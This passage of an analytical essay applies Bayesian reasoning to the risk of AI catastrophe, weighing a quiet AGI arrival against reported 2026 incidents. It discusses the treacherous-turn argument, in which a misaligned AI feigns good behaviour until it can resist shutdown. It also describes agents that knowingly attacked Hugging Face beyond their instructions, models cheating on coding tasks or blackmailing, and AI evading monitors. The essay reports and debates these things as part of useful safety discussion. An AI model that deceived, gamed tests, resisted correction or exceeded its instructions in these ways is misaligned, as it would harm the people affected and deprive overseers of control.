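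The observation is a quiet arrival: AGI in the weak sense comes into wide use and no catastrophe follows. For this example, "quiet" also excludes smaller disasters, such as an epidemic that someone designs with AI and that kills a million people. If the hypothesis is false, a quiet arrival has a probability of 0.98. The other 2% allows for disasters that don't depend on the hypothesis, such as that epidemic. If the hypothesis is true, the probability of a quiet arrival depends on why it is true:

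| Version of the catastrophe argument | Probability of a quiet arrival | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after a quiet arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger begins at a threshold well above today's models | 0.97 | 0.99 | 29.8% |
| Serious harm should be visible early | 0.60 | 0.61 | 20.8% |
| Models at today's level should already cause a catastrophe | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.1% |

For the version with early harm, the ratio is 0.60/0.98, or 0.612. Multiplying the starting odds of 0.429 by this gives odds of 0.262, which is a probability of 0.262/1.262, or 20.8%.

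Most people who worry about AI are unsure which version is right. Suppose someone whose estimate is 30% gives the threshold version a weight of 70%, the version with early harm 25%, and the version about today's models 5%. The average probability of a quiet arrival is then about 0.83, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.85 and lowers the estimate to 26.7%.

The threshold version now accounts for about 82% of the remaining risk, the version with early harm for 18%, and the version about today's models for almost none. So a quiet arrival should make this person slightly less worried, and much more confident that any danger lies beyond a threshold. It would also do little to weaken the argument for gradual disempowerment, since the early stages of disempowerment may look like prosperity.

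The break-ins and deception of 2026 raise the estimate. If they were 1.5 times as probable under the hypothesis as without it, the odds rise from 0.364 to 0.545. The estimate is then about 35%, which is higher than before AGI arrived.

### How far the result depends on the inputs

The figure of 1.5 is an assumption, and the result depends on it. Any ratio above about 1.18 outweighs the reassurance from the quiet arrival and leaves the estimate higher than where it started. Someone who attributes the incidents entirely to badly designed tests might use a ratio of 1 and stay at 26.7%, while someone who uses a ratio of 3 ends up at 52%. They disagree about how strongly the incidents count as evidence of risk, and the calculation can't settle that.

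The result also depends on the starting weights. If the person had given only 30% to the threshold version, 60% to the version with early harm and 10% to the version about today's models, the quiet arrival would have lowered the estimate to about 22%, and the incidents would have raised it back to about 30%.

The starting estimate matters most. With the original weights, a person who starts at 5% goes down to 4.3% and then up to 6.3%, while a person who starts at 90% goes down to 88% and then up to 92%. They have seen the same evidence and still disagree almost completely, which is roughly what has happened in the public debate.

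Many of the incidents involved similar models, similar training and tests with similar faults, so the tenth adds much less evidence than the first did. It is easy to overlook this and raise the estimate too far. Treating ten incidents as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the estimate to about 95%.

Using one ratio for every version also simplifies the calculation. Suppose the incidents have a ratio of 1.3 on the threshold version and 2.4 on the others. The average is still about 1.5, so the estimate stays at about 35%, but the threshold version's share falls back from 82% to about 71%. Someone who had decided that no harm would be visible before the threshold should also reconsider that.

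### Evidence has to count both ways

A person who uses likelihood ratios can't treat every outcome as support for the same conclusion. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) states the rule. If H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence, then

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

Your current estimate must equal the average of the estimate you would hold after seeing the evidence and the one you would hold after not seeing it, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If that average is higher or lower than your current estimate, you should already have changed your estimate.

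The illustrative example follows this rule. Before AGI arrived, the person in it would have given a quiet arrival a probability of about 93.5%. A quiet arrival lowers their estimate of the risk to 26.7%, and a disaster would have raised it to about 78%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by 93.5% and 6.5%, is 30%. The quiet arrival changes the estimate only a little because the person expected it, whereas a disaster would have been very surprising.

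Yudkowsky's main historical example is the *Cautio Criminalis*, which the priest Friedrich Spee wrote in 1631 after hearing the confessions of many condemned witches. Courts treated a bad life as proof of an accused woman's guilt, but they treated a good life the same way, because witches were supposed to try to appear virtuous. They took both fear and calm in prison as signs of guilt. Anyone who saw a single trial would have heard only half of this reasoning, and it might have sounded sensible. Spee had seen enough trials to notice that no behaviour could have helped the accused.

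The same rule applies to AI. Someone who counts the attack on Hugging Face as evidence of danger has to accept that a year without such attacks would have been some evidence of safety. How strong that evidence would have been depends on how strongly they had expected an attack. Suppose they gave an attack a 90% chance if the hypothesis is true and a 60% chance if it is false. The ratio for the attack is 1.5, but the ratio for a year without one is 0.1/0.4, which would have lowered the estimate from 26.7% to about 8%. If they had given the attack chances of 30% and 20%, its ratio would still be 1.5, but a year without one would have lowered the estimate only to about 24%. So a person who says the attack was just what they expected implies that a year without one would have reassured them a lot.

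By the same rule, sceptics who dismiss bad behaviour in a test because the test was artificial should also give little weight to good behaviour in an equally artificial test.

### Reasons to think the calm will not carry over

Some people who worry about AI think that years of good behaviour by weaker systems would be very weak evidence about stronger ones. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a **treacherous turn**. While a misaligned system is weak, it has a reason to behave well, because people would retrain it or switch it off if it didn't. Once it is strong enough to defeat people, it no longer has that reason, and it acts against them without warning. Before then, a better understanding of its position makes it behave better. A safe system would behave well too, so the likelihood ratio for good behaviour is close to 1.

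To fake good behaviour, a system must have lasting aims, understand what people would do to it, and hide its intentions consistently. The chatbots of 2023 probably couldn't do this, so their good behaviour was unlikely to be a trick. But we can't infer from it how a system that could do this would behave.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about the first critical try doesn't depend on deception. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes the relevant passage from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The passage describes a gap between the time before AI is able to kill everyone or resist correction and the time after. "Ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap", but they have to work after it, on the first attempt. A method of alignment might work on every weak system, without any of them pretending to be aligned, and still fail on a strong one.

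The story of the turkey illustrates a similar point about records in general. Bertrand Russell told it about a chicken in 1912, and Nassim Taleb later changed the bird to a turkey. A farmer feeds a turkey every day for 1,000 days. Each meal makes the turkey more confident that the farmer is its friend, so its confidence is highest the day before the farmer kills it.

The turkey's mistake is to ignore the likelihood ratio. A farmer would feed it every day whether he loved turkeys or was fattening it for a holiday, so the meals don't show which kind of farmer it has. What happened to last year's turkeys would be better evidence. The meals do rule out some other possibilities. If the farmer had a 1% chance of killing the turkey each day, it would have about one chance in 23,000 of surviving for 1,000 days. A long calm is therefore strong evidence against a danger that is equally likely to strike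 at any time, but almost no evidence against one that arises only at a particular date or level of ability.

People are in a better position than the turkey in some ways, because they can experiment on a model, change it and read its written reasoning. But they have no earlier superintelligence to study.

### Whether any observation could count

These reasons are plausible separately, but together they can be used to explain away almost any result. If a weak system behaves well, it was too weak to be relevant; if a stronger one does, it may be waiting; and if it behaves badly, that confirms the danger. Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, make roughly this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. They say that a theory of how training shapes AI should also make predictions about earlier systems, and that one that doesn't is "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't demand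 proof from an actual hostile superintelligence.

They compare suspicion of well-behaved AI with suspicion of a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office. The biscuits alone can't rule out a plan to poison everyone, but nobody takes that idea seriously without some specific evidence. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks deception is likely just because it is possible. The comparison itself is weaker, because we have a lot of experience of colleagues and know that hardly any are poisoners. Developers have also trained the models to seem friendly, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, whereas nobody trained the colleague to bring biscuits.

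Barnett and colleagues also risk making their own view impossible to refute. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic outbursts by models as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all recognisably human behaviours, so the list supports the theory that models have human-like drives. But developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, and it's hard to think of any misbehaviour in words that no person has ever shown. One reader also commented under the essay that a human-like system with too much power might be dangerous enough.

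A system can also be strange and still be safe to use. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* cites image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but are still reliable enough for many purposes. The essay gives strange but well-behaved AI a better chance of working than Yudkowsky and Soares do, though it calls relying on such systems at superhuman levels "extremely dangerous".

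Another reader defended arguments from theory, saying that if there are good reasons to expect a behaviour only in very capable systems, its absence from weak ones isn't an objection. This reader also complained that when researchers do produce the behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as a toy. Both points seem to me to describe the debate fairly, but a theory that predicts nothing until it is too late gives people little reason to believe it over its rivals.

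Barnett and colleagues doubt that a sharp line separates "before" from "after". They point out that nobody could switch Microsoft off as easily as a tool, but that it couldn't take over the world either. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, where the systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people can notice problems and correct them. They say this process of correction made language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

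If this continuity holds, good behaviour in one generation of models is fairly good evidence about the next, provided that developers build both in much the same way and that the earlier models had real opportunities to misbehave. It is weaker evidence about models much further ahead. If good behaviour had a 95% chance of carrying over at each step, it would have only about a 60% chance of lasting through ten steps. Developers can improve these odds by testing each generation before they build the next, but only if they stop when a test goes badly.

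However, AI behaviour could change suddenly even if ability grows gradually, because some system will still be the first that could take over. An accountant who would steal only a sum large enough to retire on looks honest while he has access only to smaller sums, no matter how slowly the firm increases his access.

But a firm with a thousand such accountants would probably catch a few, because some would misjudge the moment and steal too early. Similarly, if many AI systems are misaligned, understand their situation and are imperfect at judging their own strength, some should make failed attempts to gain lasting power. If large numbers of capable agents worked for years with real access and none made such an attempt, this would be substantial evidence against the treacherous turn. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't count, since the agents were only trying to pass a test.

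### Whether AI would grasp human values

Language models have already provided a test of some narrower predictions. Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) examines what Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI had expected. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, a person wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie grants the wish without keeping her safe. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI.

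Barnett distinguishes two problems: expressing what people value in a form that a machine can use, and making the machine pursue it. He thinks the MIRI researchers expected both to be hard, and that GPT-4 is evidence that the first is easier than they thought. People can ask it whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's. It also usually does what they meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett denies that MIRI ever expected AI not to understand human values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them.

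Yudkowsky replied in the discussion under Barnett's post that he had never since 1996 thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said the difficulty was in shaping what it wants. Soares had similarly said that "the hard bit is in making it care".

An AI with false beliefs about chemistry will get its experiments wrong, and those failures help to correct it. Bad aims need not cause such failures, since an AI can have them and still be excellent at chemistry. Developers can try to correct bad aims by penalising bad behaviour in training, and this evidently works to some extent. But they can penalise only the behaviour they notice, so they may also teach a system to hide it.

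One participant told Yudkowsky that everyone agreed about superintelligence and that the dispute was about what comes before it. The participant said that the world had turned out "much more gradual than you expected" and that the order in which abilities appeared was informative. This seems right. Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would get so good at language so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence, which is clearly not how things have gone.

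Bensinger thought this was good news for alignment only if someone could say how to use it. He thought an AI that consults GPT-4 about right and wrong was no more of a solution than one that phones a stranger. Another participant objected that a stranger is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decisions. Another suggestion was to make systems think in text that people can read. Developers have since done this on a large scale, and it helped investigators work out why the agents attacked Hugging Face. This benefit may not last if models keep getting better at evading monitors.

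The attack is also an unusually clear example of understanding without caring, since agents joined it knowing that it was unethical. Even so, Vojta Kovarik, who shares much of MIRI's view, wrote in the same discussion that current models do care about our preferences, and that the problem is to make powerful ones care robustly. He said he would change his mind if there were a model that people could not trick into ignoring its safeguards, even without extra filters on its inputs and outputs. Barnett and colleagues say this kind of statement is missing.

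Yudkowsky's response also weakens the charge that he lets no evidence count against his view. He called the central role of language models "a small update in favor of alignment success", and the rise of deep learning, because its workings are so opaque, a huge update against it. People may dispute the sizes of these updates, but he counts evidence in both directions.

How much this should lower an estimate of risk depends on what the estimate was based on. Barnett wrote a year later that fears of AI rigidly following a badly stated goal were misguided as applied to current language models. Someone who mainly had that fear should be much less worried now, but someone who always thought the hard part was making AI care should be only slightly less worried, and should admit to having been wrong about the timing.

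### Whether agents built on language models are easier to direct

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reach a much more optimistic conclusion in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to carry out different mental tasks, such as planning or recalling what has happened. It keeps its goal and plans in ordinary language, so it behaves as though it has beliefs and desires, and people can predict it in roughly the way they predict one another.

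They argue that this design helps with three problems:

- **Reward misspecification** occurs when developers reward something other than what they want. With a language agent, they can state the goal in English.
- **Goal misgeneralisation** occurs when a system learns a goal that merely coincided with the right one in training. A delivery robot might learn to look for red doors if every customer in training had one. A written goal leaves less room for this.
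- **Uninterpretability** means that people can't tell why a system acts as it does. They can read a language agent's plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought the rise of language agents should reduce the probability of a misalignment catastrophe, given AGI, by roughly a factor of ten. For someone who starts at 30%, that means a likelihood ratio of about 1/14, which is far stronger evidence than the ratio of 0.85 for the quiet arrival in the illustrative example.

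Agents of this general kind are now common, and the evidence since 2023 doesn't support such a large reduction. A written goal helps only if the underlying model is trying to achieve it. Developers now train models on long tasks with reinforcement learning, so misspecified rewards can again shape the model's own goals. Training had reinforced cheating before the attack on Hugging Face, and the agents involved went well beyond their written instructions. Still, readable plans have been useful, and most agents follow most instructions, so some reduction seems reasonable.

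When the paper was new, a commenter on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's post asked whether language agents would be too slow to compete with other designs, whether they would be vulnerable to attacks on the underlying model, and how the world would get from having such agents to being safe in the long run. The worry about slowness looks weaker now that language agents are so widely used, but the other two remain.

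In a 2024 paper, Yum objected that malicious people can do more harm with AI systems that reliably obey them, and concluded that work on aligning AI is probably bad for safety overall. Kirk-Giannini replied that he shares many of Yum's concerns, but that the original paper was about catastrophes in which people lose control of AGI. Both points can be true, because an agent that is easier to direct is less likely to act against its owner but more useful to a terrorist. Evidence that agents are easier to direct should therefore lower our estimate of the risk of losing control, and may raise our estimate of the risk of misuse.

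### What survivors can learn

Another reason to distrust a calm record is that people can only observe histories in which AI hasn't killed everyone. The past may therefore look safer than it was, much as a survey of firms that are still trading makes business look safer than it is. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Anthropic shadow* (2010) applied this idea to the risk of human extinction in general.

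Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that nobody could discover an extinction in their own past but denies that this biases estimates from the historical record. Russian roulette shows why survival can still be informative. Suppose a man thinks his six-chamber revolver is equally likely to hold one bullet or five. He pulls the trigger and survives. He could not have observed any other result, but his chance of surviving was five in six with one bullet and one in six with five. He should now be about 83% confident that there was one bullet.

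Even people who reject this reasoning can learn from smaller disasters, because those leave many witnesses. If AI had caused an epidemic that killed a million people, more than eight billion would still be alive to know about it. Permanent disempowerment would leave witnesses too. If AI disasters come in many sizes and small ones are more common, as with earthquakes, the lack of medium-sized ones is real evidence that very large ones are unlikely. It is little evidence against a single all-or-nothing event, and that would be true even if people could observe their own extinction.
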